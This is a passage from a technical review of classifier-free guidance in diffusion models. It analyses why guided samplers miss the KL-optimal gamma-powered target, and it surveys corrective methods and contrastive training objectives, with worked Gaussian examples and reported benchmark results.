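Chidambaram and colleagues study the extreme case of two classes that do not overlap. The classifier's probability for a clean image is then always 0 or 1, and raising it to a power doesn't change it. The gamma-powered distribution is therefore the plain conditional distribution at every γ, and E[p(c|x₀)^γ | xₜ] equals pₜ(c|xₜ). Guidance nevertheless raises pₜ(c|xₜ) to the power γ. For two noisy images with class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the correct weights have a ratio of 1.8, but guidance at γ = 3 uses 0.729/0.125 ≈ 5.8. The Rényi correction would have to cancel all of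 the extra guidance.

Guided samples therefore drift towards the edge of the chosen class. The two classes overlap once noise is added, and a noisy image is more likely to belong to the chosen class the further it lies from the other one. Guidance pushes samples in that direction, even though the reward does not depend on position within the class. Chidambaram and colleagues prove, for two classes on separate intervals, that nearly all samples from the ODE end up close to the outer edge of the chosen interval as guidance gets stronger.

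They also prove a result for overlapping clusters, N(1, 1) and N(−1, 1). When the extra guidance η is large enough, samples guided towards the right-hand cluster almost always land beyond √η. The gamma-powered distribution also moves outwards, but far more slowly. At η = 100 its peak is near x = 2.5, while √η is 10. Chen, Xu and Bu observed a similar excess in two dimensions. The mean of their target moved only mildly as γ rose, whereas guided samples at γ = 5 formed clouds that were too narrow, with some points where the original data are rare.

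All these results assume exact or nearly exact scores. Score errors can make the mismatch worse, because strongly guided paths first move beyond the range of the data and then come back. Chidambaram and colleagues construct cases in which an arbitrarily small average score error, combined with strong enough guidance, stops most samples from returning.

*Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* includes a test on ten evenly spaced points on a circle, where outcomes can be counted. Without the condition, all ten points are equally likely. With it, each of four neighbouring points is twice as likely as each of the other six. The gamma-powered distribution therefore gives those four points equal probabilities at every γ, and at γ = 9 each should receive 24.9% of the samples. The test drew 200,000 samples with DDIM at each of several guidance scales and assigned each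 sample to its nearest point.

| γ | Rarest preferred point relative to the most common, KL-optimal | The same ratio in guided samples |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.665 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.368 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.193 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.099 |

At γ = 9, the sampler almost never produced the two preferred points at the ends of the group. Noise blurs each of them into a less likely neighbour, which lowers the average that guidance acts on. The path formula predicted the observed frequencies closely, with a total variation distance (the share of probability that would have to move to make two distributions equal) of about 1% to 2%. Guidance therefore produces too few of these points even with exact scores, so the shortage is not due to training error.

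### DDPM guidance as two simpler steps

The stochastic sampler's output has no comparable formula, but Bradley and Nakkiran show what each small step does. Their theorem uses Langevin dynamics, which repeatedly moves a sample slightly along the score of a fixed density and adds fresh noise. After enough repetitions, the samples follow that density.

Write s_c for the conditional score and s_u for the unconditional one. A DDPM step with guidance moves the sample along g² times the guided score, γ s_c + (1−γ) s_u, and adds noise of strength g. An ordinary DDIM step for the conditional model accounts for ½ g² s_c of this movement. What remains is

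½ g² [(2γ−1) s_c + (2−2γ) s_u],

together with all of the fresh noise. The bracket is a guided score with 2γ−1 in place of γ, so the remainder is exactly a Langevin step aimed at

pₜ(x|c)^(2γ−1) pₜ(x)^(2−2γ).

In the limit of small steps, DDPM with guidance scale γ is therefore equivalent to alternating unguided conditional DDIM steps with Langevin steps at power 2γ−1. Bradley and Nakkiran call this a predictor-corrector method, in which the DDIM predictor lowers the noise level and the Langevin corrector then adjusts the sample at the new level. At γ = 1 both parts use the conditional distribution, and the theorem reduces to the known result that DDPM is DDIM plus Langevin dynamics.

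The corrector's target distribution is sharper than the nominal target, but the corrector takes only one short step before the noise level changes, so it never fully reaches that distribution. In the Gaussian example at γ = 3, the corrector's target has power 5, which gives a variance of 1/3 at zero noise. The predictor alone would produce the conditional variance of 1, and the actual output has a variance of 0.3875. At large γ, the DDPM variance and the corrector's target variance are both close to 1/γ.

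Bradley and Nakkiran checked the equivalence on Stable Diffusion XL, a text-to-image model. They compared 200 steps of guided DDPM with 100 pairs of DDIM and Langevin steps at power 2γ−1, and both methods produced images with similar degrees of guidance. The theorem does not cover guided DDIM, which is more common in practice.

### Where the match is exact

Exact sampling yields the conditional distribution at γ = 1, where guidance adds nothing, and the unconditional distribution at γ = 0. For γ > 1, the guided score is correct whenever the Rényi divergence R(xₜ) has the same value, zero or not, for every xₜ at a given noise level, because its gradient is then zero.

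Two Gaussians with equal covariance meet this condition. In one dimension, let the conditional data follow N(m_c, v) and the unconditional data N(m, v), and add noise of variance σ². Given xₜ, the completions with the condition have mean

(σ² m_c + v xₜ)/(v + σ²)

and variance v σ²/(v + σ²). Without the condition, m replaces m_c and the variance is the same. The two means differ by σ²(m_c − m)/(v + σ²), and xₜ has cancelled. For Gaussians of equal variance, the Rényi divergence of order γ is γ/2 times the squared difference in means divided by the variance, so

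R = γ σ² (m_c − m)² / [2v(v + σ²)].

This depends on the noise level but not on xₜ. The guided score is

−[x − m_c − η(m_c − m)]/(v + σ²),

which is precisely the score of N(m_c + η(m_c − m), v) after noising. Guidance shifts the mean and leaves the variance alone, as the KL-optimal distribution requires. With m = 0, m_c = 1, v = 1 and γ = 3, both DDPM and DDIM would produce N(3, 1). The path formula for DDIM agrees, because the difference between the two scores is the same everywhere and normalisation removes the extra factor.

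This case cannot arise for an ordinary class label, because the ratio p(x|c)/p(x) would then be at most 1/p(c), whereas here it grows without limit in one direction. The example fits better when the second model is a separate reference rather than an average over all the classes.

In high dimensions, the guided sampler can come close to the target distribution even where R is not constant. *Understanding Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pavasovic et al., 2025) studied two round Gaussian clusters whose separation grows with the square root of the dimension. In 2 dimensions, guided samples overshot the cluster's mean and had too little variance. In 200 dimensions, both errors nearly vanished, even at γ = 16. Guidance acts early in sampling, while a noisy sample could still belong to either cluster. Once the sample clearly belongs to one, the conditional and unconditional scores coincide, so guidance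 has no further effect. In high dimensions this happens while much of the noise is still present, and the remaining steps of ordinary conditional sampling remove the displacement that guidance caused.

Pavasovic and colleagues target the plain conditional distribution. For such well-separated clusters, this is very nearly the same as the gamma-powered distribution at any ordinary γ. So the sampler reaches the KL-optimal distribution in a setting where the reward changes almost nothing. Classes of real images can overlap and have internal structure, so the result does not automatically carry over to them.

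Metzer, Elad and colleagues (2026), in *Perception–Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling*, measured the gap in a trained image model, DiT-XL/2, on ImageNet classes. They plotted the gain in average log-ratio against the KL divergence from the conditional distribution. The gamma-powered distributions form a frontier because they have the largest gain at each KL divergence. In the Gaussian example, the guided output distributions lie on this frontier, but further along it than γ implies. An output distribution off the frontier is not KL-optimal for the log-ratio reward at any β.

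For stochastic guidance, Metzer and colleagues calculated the KL divergence between guided and unguided sampling paths from quantities that the sampler already computes. It equals η²/2 times the squared difference between the model's two predictions of the clean image, accumulated along the guided paths. This overstates the divergence between the distributions of finished images, because different paths can lead to the same image, so they also estimated how large the overstatement could be. For the zebra class, even the lowest divergence that this estimate allowed was above the frontier at every guidance scale they tested. Their theory assumes exact predictions and the frontier is itself an estimate, but the measurement indicates that, for this class, changing β alone would not make guided sampling KL-optimal.

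## Ways to restore the KL-optimal target

The scores that a sampler needs to reach the KL-optimal distribution, those of its noised versions, have an exact formula for any reward. Let q be the reference model. Noising p★ ∝ q exp(r/β) to level t means averaging over completions, as with the gamma-powered distribution, so pₜ★(x) is proportional to qₜ(x) times the average of exp(r(x₀)/β). Taking the gradient of the logarithm gives

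∇ log pₜ★(x) = ∇ log qₜ(x) + ∇ log E[exp(r(x₀)/β) | xₜ = x].

The quantity β log E[exp(r(x₀)/β) | xₜ] is the soft value function. Uehara and colleagues describe it as a look-ahead function, because it predicts the final reward from an unfinished sample. Unlike the average reward, it gives extra weight to completions with higher reward, and a small β puts most of the weight on the best ones. If half of the completions of xₜ have reward 0 and half have reward 2, the average is 1, but the soft value is 1.43 at β = 1 and 1.86 at β = 0.2.

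For guidance, the reference is the unconditional model and the reward is log p(c|x₀). At β = 1 the average is pₜ(c|xₜ) and the formula returns the conditional score, so a conditional diffusion model has already learned the gradient of the soft value function for this β. A smaller β requires the average of p(c|x₀)^γ, which ordinary training does not provide. Guidance instead multiplies the correction for β = 1 by γ, and the Rényi correction is the difference between this and the exact correction.

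### The cost of looking ahead

The average is taken over every image that xₜ could become, and *How to Guide Your Flow* (2026) notes that computing it is intractable in high dimensions. Practical methods use substitutes that need less computation.

One substitute for the soft value is the reward of the network's single estimate of the clean image. *CoDe* (Singh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) uses it to approximate the average reward, which is itself a substitute for the soft value. The estimate is an average over completions and can be unlike any of them. If x₀ is equally likely to be −1 or 1 and the reward is x₀², every completion has reward 1, but the estimate is 0 and has reward 0. CoDe runs N copies of the sampler for a block of steps, keeps the copy with the highest estimated reward, and repeats. This takes about N times as much sampling computation but doesn't need the gradient of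 the reward. Computing that gradient can take a lot of memory. In an experiment reported in *GLASS Flows* (2025), backpropagating a reward to the noisy image exceeded the memory of 80 GB GPUs.

Another substitute is to draw k completions and average exp(r/β) over them. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, solved this case for Gaussian data with variance v and the reward −(x − a)². The KL-optimal variance is v/(1 + 2v/β), but with k = 1 the sampler produces v exp(−2v/β). For v = β = 1 these are 0.333 and 0.135. With one completion the logarithm cancels the exponential, so the sampler follows the average reward instead of the soft value. Adding completions helps slowly, because the output can move from the k = 1 result only by a distance of order √(log k). *Interacting particle guidance for sampling reward-tilted generative priors* (2026) notes that the estimate does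 converge, and that drawing completions takes less compute with flow maps, which are networks trained to jump from a noisy sample to a finished one.

Dandapanthula and Boffi also propose a correction that takes no extra compute. It replaces 1/β with (1/β)/(1 + 2s²/β), where s² is the variance of the completions, which reduces the weight on the reward at high noise. The correction is exact for Gaussians with equal variance in all directions, but for other data the assumed variance must be tuned.

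The correction does not help the sampler choose between distant clusters. Suppose two such clusters are equally common and the reward is lower by a constant R everywhere in the left one. The reward's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so half of the samples end up in each cluster for any finite k. The KL-optimal share in the right cluster is 1/(1 + exp(−R/β)), or 88.1% at R = 2β. Picking the best of n finished samples makes that share 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, whatever R is. At R = 2β, this is close to the target for n = 3 (87.5%) but well above it for n = 10 (99.9%).

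Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can sample from the KL-optimal target quickly for every reward. Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards*, prove this using the partition problem, which is to decide whether the numbers in a list can be given plus or minus signs so that they sum to zero. Their reference model picks signs at random, and the reward is a negative multiple of the squared sum. If a solution exists, almost all KL-optimal samples are solutions, so a fast sampler would solve an NP-hard problem quickly. The proof relies on extremely large numbers, so it does not rule out an algorithm whose running time grows polynomially with their magnitude. Gupta, Jalal and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable*, prove a similar result for reconstructing data from a noisy measurement.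 Neither result establishes whether sampling is hard for guidance, because a guided sampler also has the conditional score, which is enough to sample from the target at γ = 1.

Linear rewards are easy. If r(x)/β = u·x and noising adds Gaussian noise of variance σ², the formula of Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi becomes

∇ log pₜ★(x) = u + ∇ log qₜ(x + σ²u).

If the log-ratio is linear, u·x, the exact method needs only one evaluation of the existing network, to get the unconditional score at the shifted point x + γσ²u. Guidance in effect takes the unconditional score at x and x + σ²u and extrapolates along a straight line. This gives the same answer if the score is itself linear, as a Gaussian's is. Guidance is therefore exact for two Gaussians of equal covariance, whose log-ratio is linear.

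McDonald and Bartlett (2026), in *Internal Guidance as a Sampling Method for Tilted Diffusion Models*, extend the shift to any yes-or-no reward on discrete data. They code the data as −1s and 1s and add the reward as one more coordinate, which makes the reward linear. The shifted points lie outside the range of a normal network's training data, so they train on randomly rescaled data. They test the method on small problems, namely a 12-dimensional Ising model, Sudoku puzzles and handwritten digits. Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment*, give a method for convex rewards that depend on only a few directions in the data. Its running time is exponential in the number of directions. It does not apply even when the reward is the log-ratio of N(0, 1) to N(0, 2), because that log-ratio is −x²/4 plus a constant, which is concave.

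### Is a varying weight enough?

A guided sampler already computes both scores, so the cheapest repair would keep the guidance formula and let its weight change with the noise level. In one dimension this can work perfectly. Take the earlier Gaussian example at γ = 3, with unconditional variance 2, conditional variance 1 and target variance 0.5. At noise variance σ², the weight w must satisfy

w/(1+σ²) + (1−w)/(2+σ²) = 1/(0.5+σ²),

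which gives

w = 1.5 (1+σ²)/(0.5+σ²).

The guidance weight rises from 1.5 at high noise to 3 at zero noise, so a constant weight of 3 is twice as large as it should be at the start of sampling.

On a second, independent axis with unconditional variance 4 and conditional variance again 1, the target variance is 0.4, and the same calculation gives w = 1.2 (1+σ²)/(0.4+σ²).

| Noise variance σ² | Exact weight, first axis | Exact weight, second axis |
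|---|---|---|
| very large | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1.57 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.71 |
| 0.1 | 2.75 | 2.64 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 |

A single weight is correct for both axes only when the noise reaches zero. Letting the weight also depend on the noisy sample does not help, because a scalar only rescales the difference between the two scores, and the exact correction here points in a different direction except at points on one of the axes.

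The result can still be right when the score is wrong at intermediate noise levels. *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* extends its path formula to weights that vary with noise, and in principle errors at different levels can cancel. In this example, DDIM with a weight of 0.15 for σ² above 1 and 4.61 for σ² below 1 gives exactly the right variance on both axes, 0.5 and 0.4.

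That schedule is strange because it begins close to unconditional sampling. But any schedule that works here must use a guidance weight below 1 at some noise level, because extra guidance always reduces the logarithm of the variance at least 1.5 times as much on the second axis as on the first, and the target ratio is only 1.32. Each further axis adds another condition. A 50-step sampler has 50 weights to choose, and image distributions have far more than 50 directions, so an exact match is unlikely.

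### Schedules in practice

Many published schedules have aims other than restoring the KL-optimal target. The schedule in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* evens out the contributions of different noise levels to the path formula, because constant guidance gives high noise levels much more influence. It is not fitted to the gamma-powered distribution.

Chen, Xu and Bu choose the guidance weights to minimise KL(output‖p★), where p★ is the gamma-powered distribution and the output is the distribution the deterministic sampler produces. The regularised reward is J = β log Z − β KL(p‖p★), so this is the same as maximising J over all the distributions that a schedule can reach. Here the reward is log p(c|x), the reference is the unconditional model, and β is 1/γ.

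The output density has no known closed form, so Chen, Xu and Bu track how the reward and the KL divergence change along the sampling paths. This requires only generated samples, the two scores, and a random estimate of the divergence of the scores' difference (the sum of each component's derivative along its own coordinate). The method optimises one weight per sampling step and leaves the diffusion model frozen. It proposes changes to the weights while holding the paths fixed, then reruns the sampler to check them.

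The method finds the best distribution it can reach, which may not be the KL-optimal one. With 10,000 ImageNet-512 images from DiT-XL/2, the best FID was 5.29 with a learned schedule and 5.79 with constant guidance. Limiting guidance to a fixed range of noise levels gave 5.33, so this much simpler rule achieved most of the gain. Recall was 0.691 with the learned schedule and 0.704 with constant guidance. FID compares the output with real images, so it doesn't measure how close the sampler came to the gamma-powered distribution. Chen, Xu and Bu also describe a case in which strong early guidance created a wrong structure that persisted. Their schedule started with weaker guidance and avoided this. The exact weights in the Gaussian example are also weaker at high noise.

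*Learn to Guide Your Diffusion Model* (Galashov, Pokle and colleagues, 2025) also learns the guidance weight, but its target is the true conditional distribution, which is the target at γ = 1. The weight is a function of the condition and the noise levels, trained so that guided samples match noised samples of that distribution. With exact scores there would be nothing to correct, so the learned guidance compensates for the model's errors. The paper also describes an extension to rewards.

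*Adversarial Learning of Classifier-Free Guidance Schedules* (Pokle, Doucet and colleagues, 2026) lets the weight depend on the noisy sample too. A small network outputs the extra guidance η, and a discriminator learns to distinguish guided samples from noised real images. The discriminator's output estimates the log-ratio of the two densities, and training uses this estimate to minimise KL(guided‖real) at each noise level. Training also rewards a high CLIP score for the estimated clean image and penalises large values of η.

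This objective is also a reward minus a KL penalty, but the reward is the CLIP score and the reference is the real data pooled across all prompts, so its optimum is not the gamma-powered distribution. With exact scores, small steps and no CLIP term, the best η would be zero.

Pokle and colleagues compared their weights with constant guidance at γ = 8.5. On the smaller of their two models, their weights raised the CLIP score from 0.3044 to 0.3048 but worsened FID from 29.73 to 31.31. A version whose weight did not depend on the noisy sample had a better FID, 26.91, and a lower CLIP score, 0.3037. Making the weight depend on the sample therefore raised the CLIP score slightly but made FID considerably worse, which is surprising for a method that trains its samples to resemble real data. They attribute the higher FID to adversarial training and the CLIP reward.

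### Langevin steps and weighted particles

Correctors instead use the guided densities pₜ(x|c)^γ pₜ(x)^(1−γ) as a path from noise to the KL-optimal target. At zero noise, the path ends in the gamma-powered distribution, so a sampler that stayed on it would produce samples from that target.

Langevin correctors are meant to keep samples at the guided density by taking repeated steps at each noise level. In Bradley and Nakkiran's version, as Moufad and colleagues describe it, each DDIM step is followed by a few Langevin steps that target the guided density for the current level. Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues (2025) note in *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion* that these correctors are exact only with infinitely many steps. Each step also requires computing the conditional and unconditional predictions again.

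In the Gaussian example at γ = 3, the DDIM output has variance 0.25 instead of 0.5. If each Langevin step at noise level zero adds noise of variance 0.01, it takes about 175 steps to bring the variance within 1% of the target. Steps ten times as large need far fewer repetitions but leave a lasting bias, with the variance settling at 0.526. Applying Langevin steps at every noise level leaves less to correct at the end, but the steps seldom move samples between well-separated clusters, so the proportions of samples in each cluster can stay wrong.

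Feynman-Kac correctors change how much each sample counts instead of where it goes. Skreta and colleagues run many samples, or particles, in parallel with ordinary stochastic guidance. Each particle carries a weight whose logarithm grows at the rate

½ g² γ(γ−1) ‖∇ log pₜ(x|c) − ∇ log pₜ(x)‖².

Particles gain weight where the two scores disagree. The expression for this gain also appears, with a minus sign, in the path formula for the deterministic sampler, where it measures how much probability guidance wrongly removes from paths where the scores disagree. The weights restore that probability, and they need no further network evaluations because the sampler already has both scores.

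The result is exact only in the limit of infinitely many particles, and the weights can be very uneven. Reweighting finished DDIM samples in the Gaussian example at γ = 3 would require weights proportional to exp(x²). The weights have infinite variance at γ = 3 and above, so a few extreme samples would dominate any batch. Sequential Monte Carlo reduces this problem by resampling during the run, dropping particles with low weights and duplicating those with high ones. Duplicates share a history, so a small batch is less diverse. Generating one independent image with K particles takes K times as much compute as ordinary guidance.

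The same method works for other rewards. *Theoretical Guarantees for SMC-Guided Diffusion Sampling* (2026) describes the general form, in which the diffusion model moves the particles and intermediate weights introduce the reward gradually. *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (2025) computes these weights by applying the reward to estimates of the finished sample, so the reward need not be differentiable.

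### Gibbs-like guidance

Moufad and colleagues avoid both particles and long chains of small steps. Their sampler, CFGIG, works as follows:

1. Generate a finished sample with weak guidance or none (γ₀ between 1 and 1.5 in their experiments).
2. Add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ★.
3. Remove it with the deterministic sampler, using guidance at the full γ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a total of R times.

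If step 3 used the exact score, each round would leave the gamma-powered distribution unchanged, and under suitable conditions repeated rounds would converge to it from any starting point. Step 3 instead uses the ordinary guided score, whose error is small when σ★ is small. In a Gaussian example, Moufad and colleagues prove that the limiting variance has an error of order σ★². However, the speed of convergence is also proportional to σ★², so reducing the bias requires more rounds.

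The Gaussian example at γ = 3 shows the trade-off. The initial sample comes from N(0, 1), and the target variance is 0.5.

| σ★² | Variance after two rounds | Variance in the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.439 | 0.391 |
| 0.1 | 0.838 | 0.482 |
| 0.01 | 0.980 | 0.498 |

With only two rounds, the largest noise level comes closest to the target, even though its limit is the worst. That result depends as much on stopping early as on the limit the theory describes. The situation is similar in Moufad and colleagues' image experiments, which use R = 2 and σ★ = 1 or 2.

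They tested CFGIG on ImageNet-512 with two sizes of the EDM2 image model. All methods used the same 32 sampling steps, so the additional rounds required no extra compute. FD-DINOv2 is a distance like FID that uses features from a newer vision model. Precision is the share of generated images that lie within the range of real ones.

| Model and method | FID | FD-DINOv2 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
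| EDM2-S, constant guidance | 2.30 | 88.70 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| EDM2-S, limited interval | 1.71 | 80.75 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| EDM2-S, CFGIG | 1.78 | 75.38 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| EDM2-XXL, constant guidance | 1.81 | 56.82 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| EDM2-XXL, limited interval | 1.50 | 40.08 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| EDM2-XXL, CFGIG | 1.48 | 42.87 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

CFGIG clearly beat constant guidance on both models, but it performed only about as well as guidance limited to an interval of noise levels, which does not target the gamma-powered distribution. Both methods omit guidance at high noise, which may account for most of the improvement. Using more than two rounds made the results worse, because a fixed budget leaves fewer steps for each round. Raising σ★ lowered recall, and at high values CFGIG behaved much like standard guidance.

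For text-to-audio generation, Moufad and colleagues used the AudioLDM 2 model with 200 DDIM steps and 1,000 prompts from the AudioCaps test set. The Fréchet Audio Distance, the audio counterpart of FID, was 1.78 with constant guidance, 1.74 with a limited interval and 1.61 with one round of CFGIG. Two rounds raised it to 1.74 but gave the highest Inception Score, 7.64 compared with 7.07 for constant guidance. These CFGIG runs started from γ₀ = 1.5. Starting without guidance gave a distance of 1.71 but did slightly worse than constant guidance on the other two metrics. Some early guidance therefore helped in practice, even though the theory allows any starting point.

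## Guidance as the optimum of an adaptively weighted contrastive objective

In the Gaussian example with two axes, no single guidance weight gave the correct score for the gamma-powered distribution, even when the weight could depend on the noisy sample. Li and colleagues show that guidance whose strength varies from sample to sample does arise from a different objective, a contrastive one that raises an image's likelihood under its own label relative to other labels. If each negative example in this objective is also given a suitable weight, the optimum is the ordinary guided score with a constant strength.

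### Classes that are too close together

With exact scores, plain conditional sampling would reproduce the data, so guidance would be unnecessary. Li and colleagues argue that trained models need it because the images they generate for different classes are too similar. They measured this by computing the FID between every pair of eight ImageNet classes, including Egyptian cats, park benches and bubbles, first for real images and then for images generated without guidance. The generator was SiT-XL/2, a diffusion transformer trained with REPA, which aligns a network's internal features with those of a pretrained vision model.

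All 28 pairs were closer together in the generated images than in the real ones. The difference was tiny for Egyptian cats and broccoli (312 generated, 315 real) and large for park benches and bubbles (239 and 347). Li, Wang and Qu (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Mechanisms of Classifier-Free Guidance*, had already reported weak separation in an older model at 64×64 pixels. In a simplified linear model, they found that guidance shifts samples roughly towards the class mean and amplifies class-specific features.

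| Images | Mean FID between classes |
|---|---|
| Real | 298.1 |
| Generated, γ = 1 | 249.8 |
| Generated, γ = 2 | 310.5 |
| Generated after MCLR training, γ = 1 | 287.7 |

MCLR training ends 10.4 below the real value, and guidance at γ = 2 ends 12.4 above it. Some guidance scale between 1 and 2 must match the real value, so MCLR's smaller gap does not make it the better remedy.

### The likelihood-ratio objective

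MCLR, or maximum inter-class likelihood-ratio training, maximises

E[log p_θ(x|c)] + η E[log p_θ(x|c) − log p_θ(x|c̃)],

where x is a training image, c is its label and c̃ is a random label. The first term is ordinary maximum likelihood. The second rewards the model for finding x more likely under the right label than under the random one.

The optimum follows from collecting everything that involves the model's distribution for one label c. Images of class c contribute with weight 1+η. Images of all classes contribute with weight −η, because c can be the random label for any of them. Apart from a constant factor, the total is

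∫ h(x|c) log p_θ(x|c) dx, with h(x|c) = p(x|c) + η [p(x|c) − p(x)].

The function h sums to one. If it is never negative, it is a probability distribution, and the best model is h. But h is negative wherever the ratio p(x|c)/p(x) is below η/(1+η). There, the objective grows without limit as the model's density approaches zero, so no maximum exists. Li and colleagues therefore assume that the data lie in a bounded region and that the model's density in that region never falls below a small floor. As the floor goes to zero, the optimum becomes h with its negative parts set to zero and the rest renormalised (Theorem 1).

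The earlier example with three outputs shows how this differs from the gamma-powered distribution. Here η = 1, which corresponds to γ = 2.

| Output | p(x) | p(x\|c) | h | Additive optimum | Gamma-powered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.037 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.583 | 0.463 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.417 | 0.500 |

The additive optimum gives A zero probability and leaves B more likely than C. It also distorts rare conditions less, because its density never exceeds 1+η times p(x|c). In the earlier rare-class example, the gamma-powered distribution at γ = 2 put 91% of samples in a region that holds 1% of the class, while the additive optimum at η = 1 puts 2% there.

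Like any other distribution, the additive optimum is KL-optimal for some reward. With the conditional model as reference, that reward is

β log(1 + η − η p(x)/p(x|c)).

This reward increases with the ratio p(x|c)/p(x), as the log-ratio reward does, but levels off at β log(1+η) as the ratio grows. It tends to minus infinity as the ratio decreases to η/(1+η).

To fine-tune an existing model p_ref, Li and colleagues replace the maximum-likelihood term with −KL(p_ref‖p_θ). The function h becomes p_ref(x|c) + η [p(x|c) − p(x)]. Now suppose that the existing model leaks between classes, so that

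p_ref(x|c) = (1−η) p(x|c) + η p(x).

Then h is exactly p(x|c), and fine-tuning recovers the true conditional distribution (Corollary 1). In the example, a leak of 0.5 makes p_ref 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. MCLR adds −0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, which gives the correct 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3.

Recovery requires η to equal the size of the leak, which is unknown for a real model. The form of the error is also assumed. A model with this error would sometimes produce a good image of the wrong class. The FIDs between classes show that the classes are too close, but other errors, such as a general loss of distinctive detail, could have the same effect.

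Li and colleagues checked the theory on four two-dimensional Gaussian clusters, using exact score fields instead of a trained network. Their base model had a leak of 0.75. Since a quarter of the leaked samples land in the right cluster by chance, about 56% of the base model's samples came from a wrong one. Both MCLR and guidance reduced the share of wrong-class samples as their strength increased. MCLR came closest to the true clusters at η = 0.75, as the corollary predicts. Both methods distorted the shape of the clusters when they were too strong.

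### Guidance whose strength depends on the sample

Computing a diffusion model's likelihood at every training step would take too much computation, so Li and colleagues replace each likelihood in the objective with its ELBO, which turns each term into a denoising loss. This is riskier than in ordinary training because MCLR subtracts one denoising loss from another. Each loss is an upper bound on a negative log-likelihood, but the difference between two upper bounds does not bound the difference between the negative log-likelihoods. The bounds are tight if the network's outputs at all noise levels are the scores of noised versions of a single distribution, but training does not enforce this. Li and colleagues therefore analyse the denoising objective directly.

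Fix a label, a noise level and a noisy image x. Let s be the network's output there, s_c the conditional score and s_u the unconditional one. For the images of class c that could have produced x, the average squared error of s is ‖s‖² − 2 s·s_c plus a constant. For the whole dataset, s_u takes the place of s_c. Adding the first with weight 1+η and subtracting the second with weight η gives

[(1+η) pₜ(x|c) − η pₜ(x)] ‖s‖² − 2 s·[(1+η) pₜ(x|c) s_c − η pₜ(x) s_u].

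The first bracket is hₜ(x|c), the noised version of h. Where it is positive, the minimum is at s = ∇ log hₜ(x|c), which rearranges to

s_c + α (s_c − s_u), with α = 1 / [(1 + 1/η) ρ − 1] and ρ = pₜ(x|c)/pₜ(x).

This is a guided score in which the extra guidance α varies with the noisy image instead of staying constant. α is large for noisy images that show little sign of the condition and small for those that already fit it. At ρ = 1, α equals η.

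For η = 2, α is 1/(1.5ρ − 1). The table uses the numbers from the first example of guidance, where one component of the score was 1.5 with the condition and 1.0 without it. The second column gives the coefficient of s², divided by pₜ(x).

| ρ | Coefficient of s² | Extra guidance α | Guidance scale γ | Best s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 20 | 21 | 11.5 |
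| 0.5 | −0.5 | none | none | no minimum |

Below ρ = 2/3 the coefficient is negative, and the network can lower its loss without limit by making s longer. Li and colleagues prevent this by capping the length of s at M. Wherever hₜ is negative, the optimal score then has length M and points in the direction in which hₜ rises fastest (Theorem 2, which does not specify the direction where hₜ is flat). So for images that fit the condition worst, the optimal score depends on the arbitrary choice of M.

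At high noise, an image reveals little about its class, so ρ is close to 1 and the extra guidance is close to η. Once an image clearly belongs to one of ImageNet's thousand classes, ρ is around 1,000, and with η = 2 the extra guidance is below 0.001.

This form of guidance can avoid the mismatch that keeps ordinary guidance from its target, because adding noise commutes with subtracting densities but not with raising them to a power. If h is nowhere negative, the scores ∇ log hₜ are those of noised versions of a single distribution, and an exact sampler draws from h. The ten points on a circle meet this condition. At η = 2, h is 0.229 for each of the four preferred points and 0.014 for each of the other six. A sampler using α would produce the four preferred points equally often, which constant guidance failed to do.

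For separate classes, however, h is negative wherever the other classes lie, for every value of η. Setting negative values to zero after adding noise differs from doing so before, so the argument no longer applies. Li and colleagues leave the sampler's output distribution to future work.

### A weight for each negative sample

Theorem 3 of Li and colleagues obtains constant guidance by changing how much each negative sample counts. The loss for a noisy negative y now has the weight ρ(y) = pₜ(y|c)/pₜ(y). Negatives come from the whole dataset, so y occurs with density pₜ(y), and multiplying by the weight turns this into pₜ(y|c). The expression to minimise at a noisy image x becomes

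pₜ(x|c) { [(1+η) − η] ‖s‖² − 2 s·[(1+η) s_c − η s_u] }.

The coefficient of ‖s‖² is now pₜ(x|c), which is positive everywhere because adding Gaussian noise to an image of class c can produce any x. The loss is therefore convex in s at every noisy image, with or without a bound on the length of s. Its only minimum is (1+η) s_c − η s_u, the guided score at γ = 1 + η. In the numerical example, the best s is 2.5 at all four values of ρ.

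The weight acts as a form of hard-negative mining, which concentrates training on the negatives that are easiest to confuse with the target. A noisy image from another class gets a large weight if it could plausibly be an image of class c. The weight is close to zero for implausible negatives, which are the ones that made the unweighted loss unbounded.

Completing the square shows how much the theorem proves. The weighted loss equals a constant plus the average of

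‖s − s_cfg‖²

over noisy images of class c, where s_cfg is the guided score. Minimising it is regression onto the guided score. Any vector field is the optimum of the squared distance to itself, so the existence of *some* loss with guidance as its optimum is no surprise. The theorem is informative because this loss can also take a contrastive form, with training images as positives and reweighted training images as negatives.

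Corollary 3 extends the result to any two distributions p⁺ and p⁻, where the optimum is s⁺ + η (s⁺ − s⁻). It covers autoguidance, which contrasts a strong model with a weak one, and CFGRL, which contrasts a reward-trained model with its base. This generality helps to organise the methods, but because the theorem holds for any p⁻, it gives no reason to prefer the unconditional model in that role.

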